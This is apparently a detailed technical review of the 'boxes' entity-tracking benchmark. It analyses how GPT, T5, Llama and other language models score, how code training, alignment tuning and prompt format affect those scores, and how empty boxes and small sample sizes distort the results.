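| 7 | 29 | 12.59 | 3.45 |
| All | 5,012 | 21.08 | 28.67 |

Going by the overall figures, Llama 7B beats the random baseline by more than seven points. But its advantage comes entirely from boxes that no operation has affected, which make up 26% of the questions. On all the others together, it gets 4.34% right, while the baseline gets about 14%. The overall score breaks down as

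0.26 × 97.93% + 0.74 × 4.34% = 25.5% + 3.2% = 28.7%

An overall score also depends on the mix of questions. The sampling method for the smaller set favours boxes with many operations, so the full test set should contain a larger share of untouched boxes. Tang and colleagues chose each operation with equal probability. If the 2023 program did the same for the three types, an operation affects 4/3 boxes on average, and any given box has a 17/21 chance of being unaffected. Averaged over the 13 stages of a scenario, about 38% of questions would then be about untouched boxes. With the same accuracy in each group, Llama 7B would score around 40% on the full test set instead of 29%, although its tracking would be no better.

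The estimate seems about right, since it predicts 32 questions with exactly seven operations in the full test set, and the smaller set contains 29. Those 29 are probably all the full set has, because the researchers were looking for 100 states with a seven-operation box and would have included any others. With 29 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by over three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% extends about 18 points in each direction. The results for seven operations can therefore show only large differences between models.

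Counting the operations still doesn't separate every trivial case, because a box can change and then return to its initial state. Kim and Schuster therefore also show their main results in two panels, one for boxes whose contents differ from the initial state and one for boxes whose contents match it.

The results for Llama 7B suggest why this matters. Its accuracy is close to zero after one operation, rises to 10.53% after two, and falls again after three. This pattern would be strange for a model that tracks changes, but a model that mostly copies the initial description would produce it. Copying can't succeed after one operation, which always changes the box's contents, but it can after two, when some boxes have their original contents again. In a panel restricted to boxes with changed contents, a model that mostly copies should score close to zero after two operations as well.

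### Keeping the answers out of training data

Developers could collect the test questions and answers from the internet and train a future model on them. Kim and Schuster therefore released the dataset as a password-protected ZIP file, which a web crawler is unlikely to open. They protected the models' predictions in the same way and asked users not to post uncompressed files in other repositories. On Hugging Face, visitors must agree to share their contact information before they can open the files.

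None of this keeps the form of the task secret, because the paper prints sample questions and complete prompts. If the answers leak, other researchers can generate new scenarios with the same settings, and memorising the old answers would not help a model with those. But a model trained on thousands of leaked questions would also have practised the task, much like one fine-tuned on boxes, and would keep that advantage on new scenarios with the same wording.

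## 2023: First results with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Flan-T5 and T5

Kim and Schuster ran two experiments with the boxes. The first tested what existing models could already do, given two solved examples in the prompt and no further training. The second tested what a small model could learn when fine-tuned on tens of thousands of questions about boxes. They published most of the results as charts and gave exact scores for only a few.

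### Four models and two solved examples

Two of the four models in the first experiment came from OpenAI. One was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it mainly to predict the next word of ordinary text. The other was text-davinci-003, from the later GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI trained it on text and computer code, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

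The remaining two were Flan-T5 base, with 250 million weights, and Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion. Both are versions of T5, which Google trained to restore missing pieces of text. Google then fine-tuned them on about 1,600 tasks with instructions.

The GPT models had to write out the contents of all seven boxes in one answer. Flan-T5 often stopped after the first box, so Kim and Schuster asked it about one box at a time. The GPT models were less accurate when asked this way. Listing all seven boxes may therefore have helped them, perhaps because the list shows which objects they have already placed. Part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 could come from this difference in format.

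### Changed and unchanged boxes

Both Flan-T5 models did well on boxes that ended with their original contents and got nearly all the others wrong, as a model that only copies the initial description would. GPT-3 davinci also mostly repeated the initial state, but its accuracy on boxes that ended with their original contents fell as more operations affected them. Kim and Schuster suggest that the extra operations distracted the model. Reporting a single accuracy for both kinds of box would have hidden the copying.

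On the changed boxes, only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the strong random baseline. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated, but after seven operations it still named the full contents correctly in more than 25% of cases. A decline of this kind does not by itself show that the model stops tracking at some point. If a model applies each operation correctly with probability p, and never recovers from a mistake, its accuracy after k operations is

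pᵏ

A model that handles each operation correctly about 82% of the time would score about 25% after seven operations, since 0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25. Kim and Schuster warn that such behaviour is too unstable for critical applications.

The seven-operation figure is also the least certain, because it probably rests on only about 29 questions. The results for fewer operations, where text-davinci-003 also beat the baseline, are better evidence because they rest on many more questions.

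The prompts may have encouraged the other models to copy the description. The first solved example contains no operations, so its correct answer repeats the description word for word. In the second, six operations change five boxes and leave two unchanged. The correct answers therefore copy the description for nine of the 14 boxes.

Flan-T5's prompt showed even less, because it gave the answer for only one box per example. One answer was "the cross", the contents of a box that nothing had changed. The other was "the bag and the machine and the map", a box's initial contents with one object added. Neither answer showed an object leaving the box. The limited examples can't explain the gap between the two GPT models, which both received the same prompt. But a model might score low in this set-up because it picked up the wrong pattern from the examples, rather than because it couldn't follow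 the changes.

### Testing text-davinci-003 further

Kim and Schuster next checked whether text-davinci-003 had learned the task from the two solved examples. With AltForms, whose examples use different object names and phrases from the test, the model's accuracy fell slightly, and only for boxes affected by more than two operations. Accuracy also fell slightly when they removed the examples and gave only an instruction and a description of the answer format.

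These results make it unlikely that the model was just filling in the slots of a solved example. It probably hadn't memorised the answers either, because Kim and Schuster ran their GPT-3 experiments in January 2023, before publishing the benchmark. The model must have learned most of what it needed for the task in earlier training.

Kim and Schuster conclude that text-davinci-003 has some capacity to track entities. But the model could instead have learned a simpler rule in earlier training, such as the last-mention rule or global removal. Both rules work without solved examples, and with containers as well as boxes, so neither the prompt without examples nor AltForms can distinguish them from tracking.

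MoveContents and AmbiRef make such rules less useful, because a model cannot interpret some of the operations without knowing what a box currently holds. Kim and Schuster tested text-davinci-003 on 4,956 questions from MoveContents and 4,991 from AmbiRef. In both versions, its accuracy approached the random baseline as the number of operations increased. This suggests that in the base version the model relied partly on the names in each operation.

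MoveContents is better evidence of that than AmbiRef. Its baseline is easier to beat than the base version's, so an accuracy close to the baseline is a poor result. In AmbiRef, a model that correctly tracks the blue guitar to Box 6 but writes "the red guitar" gets no credit, even though it put a guitar in the right box. Some of the decline may therefore come from choosing the wrong adjective.

In an appendix, Kim and Schuster add results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It did considerably better than text-davinci-003 on the base version and on the two harder versions, MoveContents and AmbiRef, though its accuracy also fell as the number of operations grew. The improvement on the harder versions matters most because they leave less room for rules based on names. OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's training or architecture, so Kim and Schuster drew no conclusion about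 why it did better.

### Code training or human feedback

The two GPT models in the main comparison differ in at least two ways. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on code and with human feedback. To separate the effects of these differences, Kim and Schuster compared six models on the smaller set of 5,012 questions.

| Model | Series | Weights | Trained on large amounts of code | Further training |
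|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | none |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | human demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | not public | yes | none |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | not public | yes | human demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | not public | yes | reinforcement learning from human feedback |

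If training on human feedback produces the ability to track entities, every model except davinci and code-davinci-002 should have it. If training on code produces it, all three GPT-3.5 models should do better than all three GPT-3 models. The results matched the second prediction. Even code-davinci-002, which was not trained on human feedback, outperformed the GPT-3 models that were.

Kim and Schuster offer two possible explanations, which they present as speculation. The first is that correct code depends on keeping track of the values of variables. If a program sets x to 3, adds 2 to it, and then checks that x equals a certain number, a model has to work out that x is now 5 to predict that number. Ordinary prose may contain fewer passages in which the next word depends so directly on a changed state. The second explanation, taken from earlier work, is that code gives a model some of the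 grounding that plain text lacks.

The comparison is good evidence that human feedback was not the main cause, because some models trained with it did badly and one trained without it did well. The evidence for training on code as the cause is weaker, because the three GPT-3.5 models are not independent examples. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. The experiment in effect compares an older model family with a newer one, and anything that changed between them could explain the result.

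The GPT-3.5 models may have differed from GPT-3 in more than code. OpenAI did not disclose their sizes, and Kim and Schuster could only describe text-davinci-003 as "likely of similar size" to davinci. Outsiders also did not know how much code the newer models had been trained on, or how the rest of their training text differed. The closest pair in the table, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had the same listed kinds of further training, but even they came from different base models. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal acknowledged that secrecy about training data left the role of code unclear, and they used open models to test it.

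Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the original comparison. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for five of the six, though an older entry for code-davinci-002 gives March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gives the January date for davinci-instruct-beta as well. It also states that from then on, requests for davinci would automatically go to a new model, davinci-002. A researcher who reran the old script could therefore have tested a different model without noticing. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

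Kim and Schuster's claim in their 2023 abstract that pretraining on text alone "does not make this capacity surface" is too strong. They tested three text-trained GPT-3 models from a single family and two much smaller Flan-T5 models, all with the same short set of examples. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the apparent need for large models and code may reflect the demands of the boxes task rather than a limit on entity tracking itself.

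In the debate that Bender and Koller had started, Kim and Schuster saw GPT-3's failures as support for the view that some aspects of understanding are hard to learn from text alone. But they added that this argument may not apply to newer language models, because developers now routinely train them on code.

### Fine-tuning T5

Kim and Schuster could not use prompts alone to find out whether size was essential, because no small model had the same kind of training as GPT-3.5. Instead, they fine-tuned T5-base, a model with about 220 million weights that had done best in the 2021 study by Li and colleagues. For each version of the training data, they trained the model for one pass, in batches of eight questions. Training and testing took about three hours on a single GPU. Further passes did not substantially improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

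They tested every fine-tuned model on texts with the standard wording and up to 12 operations.

| Training data | Difference from the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | different initial states | near-perfect accuracy |
| Vocab | different object names | slightly lower accuracy |
| NumOps | at most two operations per text | above 45% even on longer sequences |
| AltForms | different object names and wording | much lower accuracy |
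| AltForms and NumOps | all of these changes | no better than the random baseline |
| Base, starting from random weights | different initial states | mostly answers that the box is empty |

The near-perfect score on the base version shows that a network of this size can do the task. Flan-T5 base has a similar number of weights but mostly copied the initial state in the first experiment, so size alone doesn't explain its failure. But the near-perfect score is weak evidence of general tracking, because the training texts use the same 100 objects and sentence patterns as the test.

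The Vocab result shows that T5 had not just memorised what happens to particular objects. T5 might still have learned a rule tied to fixed phrases such as "Remove the", because the wording stayed the same.

The NumOps results make memorisation even less likely, since T5 stayed above 45% on sequences longer than any in its training. If this figure holds after seven operations on one box, p is about 0.89 by the formula above, since 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.44. T5 seems to have learned an operation well enough to apply it repeatedly, though with frequent errors.

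Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the smaller training set. But NumOps does not separate tracking from the last-mention rule, because a model that has learned to look for the latest clause about each object can do so in a text of any length.

The most damaging result is T5's sharp drop in accuracy on AltForms, where it must connect what it learned about one phrase with the meaning of another. Kim and Schuster hold that real tracking should hardly depend on wording. By that standard, most of what T5 learned in fine-tuning was about the particular phrases in its training data.

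The change in wording affected text-davinci-003 much less than T5, but the two tests are not equivalent. Text-davinci-003 received only two AltForms examples, with no change to its weights, while T5 was fine-tuned on 90,090 AltForms questions. Fine-tuning may have made T5 worse at processing other descriptions of the same operation, so the training method could partly explain a failure on AltForms.

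The claims about wording changed between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 abstract of the first version, Kim and Schuster wrote that a fine-tuned model "can often perform non-trivial entity tracking" even when the training and test texts share almost no words. In that version, they reported AltForms accuracy of about 50% for boxes affected by at least one operation, and above-chance results when the training texts were also short. In the published abstract, they claim success only for new objects and longer sequences. This narrower claim fits the revised results, in which T5 no longer outperforms the strong random baseline when both the wording and the number of operations change.

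### Learning without pretraining

Kim and Schuster also trained T5 from random weights on the same base data to find out how much pretraining helped. This model did far worse than the pretrained one and answered that almost every box was empty.

A simple explanation for this answer is that "empty" is likely to be the most common single answer, even if most boxes contain something. With 100 objects and at most three in a box, there are 100 possible answers with one object, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three, but only one for an empty box. A network that has learned how often each answer occurs, but not how the text determines it, would do best by always choosing "empty".

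The comparison shows that one pass through the training data is not enough for a new network of this kind to find a good solution. Kim and Schuster conclude more broadly that pretraining is "crucial" for learning the task. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* reports results that make this doubtful, from small networks trained from scratch on longer versions of the boxes task. A standard network with 15.9 million weights, less than a tenth of the size of T5-base, named the contents of every box correctly in 84.6% of texts with 32 operations. The network got 97.0% of texts entirely right in another version, where every move transferred a box's whole contents without naming the objects.

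The main difference was probably the amount of training. These networks trained for 25,000 steps of 256 texts each, or 6.4 million texts including repeats, about 71 times the 90,090 questions that T5 received. Each text also required them to give the contents of all the boxes. The networks used a vocabulary of about 130 tokens, so they didn't have to learn which of many thousands of words could appear in an answer.

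Pretraining therefore seems to have allowed T5 to learn from much less data, but a network can learn the boxes task without it.

### Tracking or another skill

All these tests also require compositional interpretation, which means working out a sentence's meaning from its parts. A model that misreads "Move the bell and the brain from Box 4 to Box 5" will give the wrong contents, even if it correctly tracks the changes it does understand.

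Kim and Schuster accept that this could be the main reason for the differences between the models they tested. They cite 2022 evidence from Ben Bogin and colleagues that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in how they interpret new combinations of familiar parts. If code training improved this skill, GPT-3.5 could do better on the boxes task without tracking entities any better. The same explanation might apply to T5 on AltForms, where the unfamiliar sentences come first and any failure to understand them carries over to everything that follows.

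Comparing models that are equally accurate after a single operation would be one way to separate the two skills. If one model were less accurate than the others after four or five operations, poor reading of single sentences would be a less likely explanation. GPT-3 davinci is unsuitable for this comparison because it mostly repeated the initial state and showed little sign of using the operations.

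A model might read every sentence correctly without keeping a running record of each box. Tang and colleagues later found that the models they examined retrieved and combined the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear. The 2023 scores cannot show whether the models tested then did the same or updated each box step by step, because both methods can produce the same answer.

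## 2024 onward: Code training, model size and prompting

Kim and Schuster's suggestion that code training improves entity tracking was based on OpenAI models whose training data was secret. By 2024, Meta, DeepSeek and Google had released models that anyone could download, often in pairs made up of a general model and a version of it trained further on code. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal used these pairs to test the suggestion. They also tested the effects of extra training on mathematics and of alignment tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

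### Pairs of open models

The pairs of general and code-trained models came from three families. Meta's Llama 2 has a Code Llama counterpart at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B), DeepSeek 7B has DeepSeek-Coder, and Google's Gemma 8B has CodeGemma. According to the paper, Code Llama was trained on an extra 500 billion tokens of code and DeepSeek-Coder on an extra 2 trillion. Most developers now train their general models on some code too, so each pair compares a model trained on more code with one trained on less.

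Every model received the two solved examples from 2023, then answered the 5,012 questions from the base version by listing the contents of all seven boxes. Smaller models often broke the format, so the researchers used a program to block any token that didn't fit a fixed pattern: "Box 0 contains", some words, "Box 1 contains", some words, and so on. The model still had to choose the words that named the objects.

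This change alone raised Llama 2 70B's overall accuracy from 54.95% to 62.13%. The extra code training then raised it by about the same amount, to 69.77%. Without this control, a seven-point gap between two models might come entirely from how they lay out their answers.

The table gives accuracy, calculated from the paper's detailed results, on the 3,709 questions about boxes affected by at least one operation. The strong random baseline gets 14.1% of these right.

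| Family | General model | With alignment tuning | With added code | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8 | 24.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9 | 24.2 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.5 | 18.9 | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 8B | 24.0 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 39.4 |

Additional training on code clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B. Llama 2 7B stayed below the baseline even with this training. Gemma improved mainly on boxes with one or two operations. After four or more operations, Gemma did about as well as the baseline or worse, with or without the additional code training.

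Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal suggest that code training may work better in larger models, and that the amount of code may matter. DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama 7B are the same size, but DeepSeek-Coder was trained on four times as much additional code and got 38.4% right, compared with 11.2% for Code Llama. The two families also differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the amount of code.

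Some of the improvement comes from better copying rather than better tracking. On boxes that no operation affected, where copying the description is enough, Llama 2 7B was right only 65.5% of the time, DeepSeek 7B 71.8% and Llama 2 13B 77.1%. Their code versions scored between 91% and 97%. A model that often miscopies a list will also fail on questions that require it to copy the list and then change it. Better copying can't explain the 70B code version's ten-point lead on the affected boxes, because both 70B models got at least 99% of the unaffected boxes right.

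Model size mattered at least as much as code training. Llama 2 70B, without special code training, got 49.2% of the affected boxes right and beat the baseline at every number of operations. Code Llama 34B, which has no general counterpart in the study, got 45.5%. The Llama 2 70B result doesn't fit Drożdż and Heilbron's summary of the earlier work, which says that it found robust tracking only in large models specialised for code.

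### Single operations and longer sequences

Three models in the 2024 results are almost equally accurate after one operation, so they can be used to check whether code training only helps a model read individual sentences. Llama 2 70B Chat is the alignment-tuned version of the general model, and Code Llama 34B Instruct has both code training and alignment tuning.

| Operations affecting the box | Llama 2 70B Chat | Code Llama 70B | Code Llama 34B Instruct |
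|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 37.3 | 47.3 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 20.7 |

After four operations, Code Llama 70B leads the chat model of the same size by almost 15 points, though they start within a point of each other. This suggests that code training helps with more than reading single sentences. The smaller code model falls behind both, so size also seems to help with longer sequences. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two models can reach the same score after one operation in different ways. For example, one might handle additions perfectly but miss many removals, and would then do worse as removals accumulated.

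The study also used only the base version, where the last-mention rule works. A very similar rule works for simple programs. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, the most recent assignment gives the value of x. Code training might therefore teach a model to look for the latest statement about each object, which would raise its score without giving it a record of what each box contains. MoveContents would be a better test of this explanation, since its operations can move an object without naming it.

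### Mathematics and alignment tuning

If code helps because it is highly structured, mathematical text might help too. An earlier study reported that FLoat, a version of Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, did better than the original on a static version of the boxes task. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested FLoat on the task with operations included, along with four other models that had extra training on mathematics. The table again gives accuracy on affected boxes.

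| Starting model | Version trained on mathematics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | FLoat | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenMathMistral | 28.0 | 19.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | Llemma 7B | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Code Llama 34B | Llemma 34B | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38.4 | 41.5 |

FLoat improved from 4.34% to 5.85%, still far below the baseline, and became worse at copying unaffected boxes. Llemma 7B improved from 13.7% to 26.8% on boxes with one operation but hardly at all on boxes with more. OpenMathMistral beat its starting model only on boxes with seven operations, where it got six of 29 questions right and the starting model got three.

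The researchers acknowledge that these models don't allow a fair comparison between mathematics and code. OpenMathMistral's set of worked solutions is only 1.5 gigabytes, which they describe as two orders of magnitude smaller than Code Llama's extra code. At the usual four or so characters per token, the difference would be closer to a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-Math was trained on a more comparable 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it started from a model already trained on the extra code.

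The format of the training material also varied. FLoat and OpenMathMistral started from general models and were trained on problems written as instructions with answers. Llemma and DeepSeek-Math started from code models and were trained on material in other formats. No model in the study was trained on a large amount of mathematical text without also being trained on extra code. It therefore remains possible that training on mathematics teaches much the same skills as training on code, and that the code models had already learned most of them.

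Alignment tuning improved all five general models in the first table. Llama 2 7B gained most, from 5.8% to 24.9%, which is more than it gained from added code. The paper calls the gains in the Llama 2 family minor, which is true of the 70B model but not of the 7B one. However, the 7B model may just have become better at following the solved examples, not much better at tracking. Its accuracy on unaffected boxes also rose, from 65.5% to 88.0%, and it was still close to the baseline on boxes with three or more operations.

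The results for code models were less consistent. DeepSeek-Coder lost almost five points. Code Llama 13B gained ten points on boxes affected by one operation but lost accuracy on those affected by three to six. The best model in the study, Code Llama 70B Instruct, combined code training with alignment tuning and got 64.9% of the affected boxes right. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% after one operation to 44.8% after seven. The researchers suggest that the results may be mixed because the models' developers used different tuning methods and data.

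### More code or more training

The models in each pair differ in total training data as well as in code, which also weakens the main result. Code Llama had all of Llama 2's training and then hundreds of billions more tokens. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) make this objection to studies of such pairs. A fair test would need a third model, a version of Llama 2 trained further on the same amount of ordinary text.

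Petty and colleagues built controls of this kind by training their own models from scratch, each with about 374 million weights. In one design, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code on top, so that the total was

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

where m is the share of code. At the highest share they used, m = 0.5, the model sees 264 billion tokens. For each of these mixtures, they trained another model on the same total amount of ordinary text.

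They then fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, and tested them on sentences with familiar structures in new positions. With the simpler of two notations, the trend line rises by 14.7 points from no code to all code in the first design and by 16.5 in the second. Better formatting doesn't explain most of this rise, because code barely increased the share of formulas with balanced brackets. Code also helped with arithmetic, but it made the models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones and at some questions about word meanings and general knowledge.

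The boxes task resembles both kinds of test, since its input is plain English and its answer is a list in a fixed format. One could therefore use the results to predict either a benefit or a loss from code, and none of the tasks that Petty and colleagues discuss in detail involves entity tracking. Their models may also be too small to learn the boxes task from two examples. Researchers could still fine-tune the models on boxes, as Kim and Schuster did with the even smaller T5-base, and compare them on texts with unfamiliar wording.

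Other controlled work also finds benefits from code. In *To Code or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi et al. trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion weights. Adding code gave relative improvements of up to 8.2% on natural language reasoning and 4.2% on world knowledge over training on text alone. But according to Petty and colleagues, the same study found that performance on natural language tasks declined when code made up more than a quarter of the data.

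The evidence closest to entity tracking comes from the bAbI toy tasks. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal cite a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which adding code to the pretraining data improved scores on these tasks. No controlled training study of entity tracking from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, although the 2024 paper ends with a plan for such experiments.

Models pretrained on procedural data, meaning sequences that an explicit algorithm generates, could also be tested on boxes. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that started with abstract procedural data learned faster and did better on ordinary language, code and informal mathematics. If these models also did better on boxes,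 code training probably helps because of some structure that code shares with other procedures.

Drożdż and Heilbron cannot tell from their experiments whether tracking itself depends on training on code, because every model whose training data they could examine had been trained on some. They recommend training matched models with and without code, or tracing which training documents influence a model's answers. For the second approach, they cite *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Laura Ruis and colleagues.

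### The same model with different prompts

A model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. Tang and colleagues tested Code Llama 13B and Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in July 2024, with four prompts. The completion prompt contains only the text about the boxes and ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the". The second prompt adds an instruction. The third adds two solved examples with answers for one box, and the fourth adds two with answers for all the boxes. The first table gives Llama-3.1-70B's percentage of correct answers with each prompt.

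| Operations affecting the box | Completion | Instruction | Two examples, one box | Two examples, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 42.0 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 65.5 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 43.1 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 37.9 | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 |

Code Llama 13B did much worse. For the completion prompt, the table includes a second set of scores that leaves out questions about empty boxes.

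| Operations affecting the box | Completion | Completion, no empty boxes | Two examples, one box | Two examples, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 12.3 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

After one operation, Llama-3.1-70B gets 28.8% of questions right with the completion prompt and 91.5% with two examples that list all the boxes. This gain of almost 63 points from changing only the prompt is larger than any gain from added code in the 2024 study, where the biggest after one operation was DeepSeek's 49 points.

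Listing every box made little difference to Llama-3.1-70B, but it helped Code Llama 13B at every number of operations and tripled its accuracy after two. The GPT models of 2023 had also done better when they listed every box.

With the best prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy falls to 55.3% after seven operations. A constant success rate of 91.5% per operation would give almost the same result (0.915⁷ ≈ 0.54), although the scores in between are uneven.

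### Boxes that end up empty

With the completion prompt, Llama-3.1-70B does much better after two operations than after one, and its score keeps rising and falling after that, a pattern that increasing difficulty can't produce. Empty boxes can produce it, because a prompt that ends in "contains the" leaves no natural way to write the correct answer, "Box 1 contains nothing".

Tang and colleagues report that a large share of Code Llama 13B's errors came from failing to answer "nothing". When they left out the empty boxes, its score after one operation rose from 5.1% to 12.6%. These two figures also make it possible to estimate how common empty boxes were. If the model never got one right, the share s of questions about boxes that were not empty satisfies

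s × 12.6% = 5.1%

so s is about 0.40, and about 60% of the questions concerned an empty box. If the model got any of the empty boxes right, their share was even higher. The same calculation gives about 19% after two operations and 48% after three.

The share goes up and down because of how the researchers built the dataset. They drew the number of objects in each box from a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, then gave every empty box one object, so about 74% of boxes start with exactly one. If the first operation removes that object, the box is empty, and the next operation on it has to add something. Empty boxes are therefore more common after an odd number of operations, where Llama-3.1-70B's scores dip.

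The instruction prompt partly reverses the pattern. The model scores 75.2% after one operation, 42.0% after two and 60.3% after three, probably because it can now answer "nothing", which makes questions about empty boxes easier than the rest. A model that always gave this answer would score about 60% after one operation. The first prompt therefore understates the model's tracking ability, and the instruction prompt may overstate it.

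Even the 91.5% score includes many questions about empty boxes. If the model answered all of those correctly, it must have been right on about 79% of the others. Reporting accuracy on empty boxes separately for every prompt, as Tang and colleagues did for one, would make such estimates unnecessary.

These differences also make it hard to compare scores between studies. After one operation, Code Llama 13B got 60.8% in the 2024 study and 20.4% in the later one, although both prompts had two solved examples and asked for all the boxes. The later dataset has many more empty boxes after one operation and describes the initial state differently ("The apple is in Box 1"). Tang and colleagues also stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and they did not mention forcing its answers into a fixed format.

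Llama-3.1-70B, run at still lower precision, got 73.3% after four operations, while the best model of 2024 got 46.2%. The newer model is probably better at the task, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Written-out reasoning

All of these scores come from models that had to answer without first working through the operations in writing. The fixed format in the 2024 study required the answer to begin with the contents of Box 0, and Tang and colleagues stopped each answer at the first punctuation mark or mention of another box.

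Writing out the steps, often called chain-of-thought reasoning, should make the task much easier. A model has a fixed number of layers, or stages of computation, for each token it produces. If it answers immediately, it has to combine all the relevant operations within those layers. If it first writes "Box 2 now contains the apple, the key and the book" and the next operation removes the apple, it only has to update that sentence. Tang and colleagues add that some of the signals marking an object as removed from a particular box weaken as the text gets longer. With short written steps, a model would depend on those signals over shorter stretches of text.

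Results from other tracking tasks support this expectation. *MET-Bench* (2025) tests models on chess and on the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then swaps the cups. The moves are given as images or as text, with up to 100 moves per sequence in text. The most accurate models on the text version of the shell game were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training became much less accurate after only a few moves.

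*MET-Bench* links its results to the 2024 boxes study, citing it for the claim that training on mathematics and code improves state tracking. The study supports this claim for code but found no consistent benefit from mathematics.

No boxes-task scores were found for a reasoning model, nor any comparison of the same model with and without written-out steps. The 2024 scores come from models of the Llama 2 generation, and Llama-3.1-70B is more than two years old, so these results don't show the limits of current models. A reasoning model might well answer nearly every question in the base version correctly, since seven boxes and 12 operations are easy to track in writing. That would show that it can update a written list correctly, but little about whether it can follow the changes when it has to answer immediately.

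## 2024 and 2025: How much tracking each version of the task requires

A model that answers without writing out its steps has a fixed number of layers. Whether they are enough depends on how many of the problem's steps must be done in sequence, and that number differs greatly between versions of the boxes task.

| Version | What a correct method must do | Longest run of steps that depend on each other |
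|---|---|---|
| Static | Find the clause that names the box | One lookup |
| Base | Find the latest clause that names each object | One lookup per object, in any order |
| MoveContents, AmbiRef | Work out where an object was before each operation that doesn't fully name it | Up to one step per operation |

### The static version

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) removed the operations from the task in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their texts describe seven boxes, each labelled with a random letter and holding one object, and end with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, such as "Box F contains the". The description puts the object first ("The apple is in Box F") so that a model can't complete the sentence by repeating earlier wording. Naming one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

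They tested Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on 500 of these texts. The last column gives the accuracy of a small part of each network, the same part they had identified in Llama-7B.

| Model | Further training | Whole model, % correct | 72 attention heads, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, changing a small set of added weights | 82 | 73 |
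| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82 | 72 |

With 500 questions, the one-point gap between Llama and Vicuna could easily be chance, but the 16-point gain from arithmetic training is far too large for that. Llama-7B scored 66% here, well below its 98% on untouched boxes in the 2024 study of code training. The questions in that study repeated the wording of the description, which may explain much of the difference, though its prompts also included solved examples.

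### How Llama-7B looks up the answer

These models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-7B has 1,024 of them. To find the heads that matter for the static task, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signals between particular heads with signals from a text that had different boxes and objects and a different question. If the right answer became much less likely, they added those heads to the circuit, the part of the network that does the task. They then discarded heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 heads in four groups.

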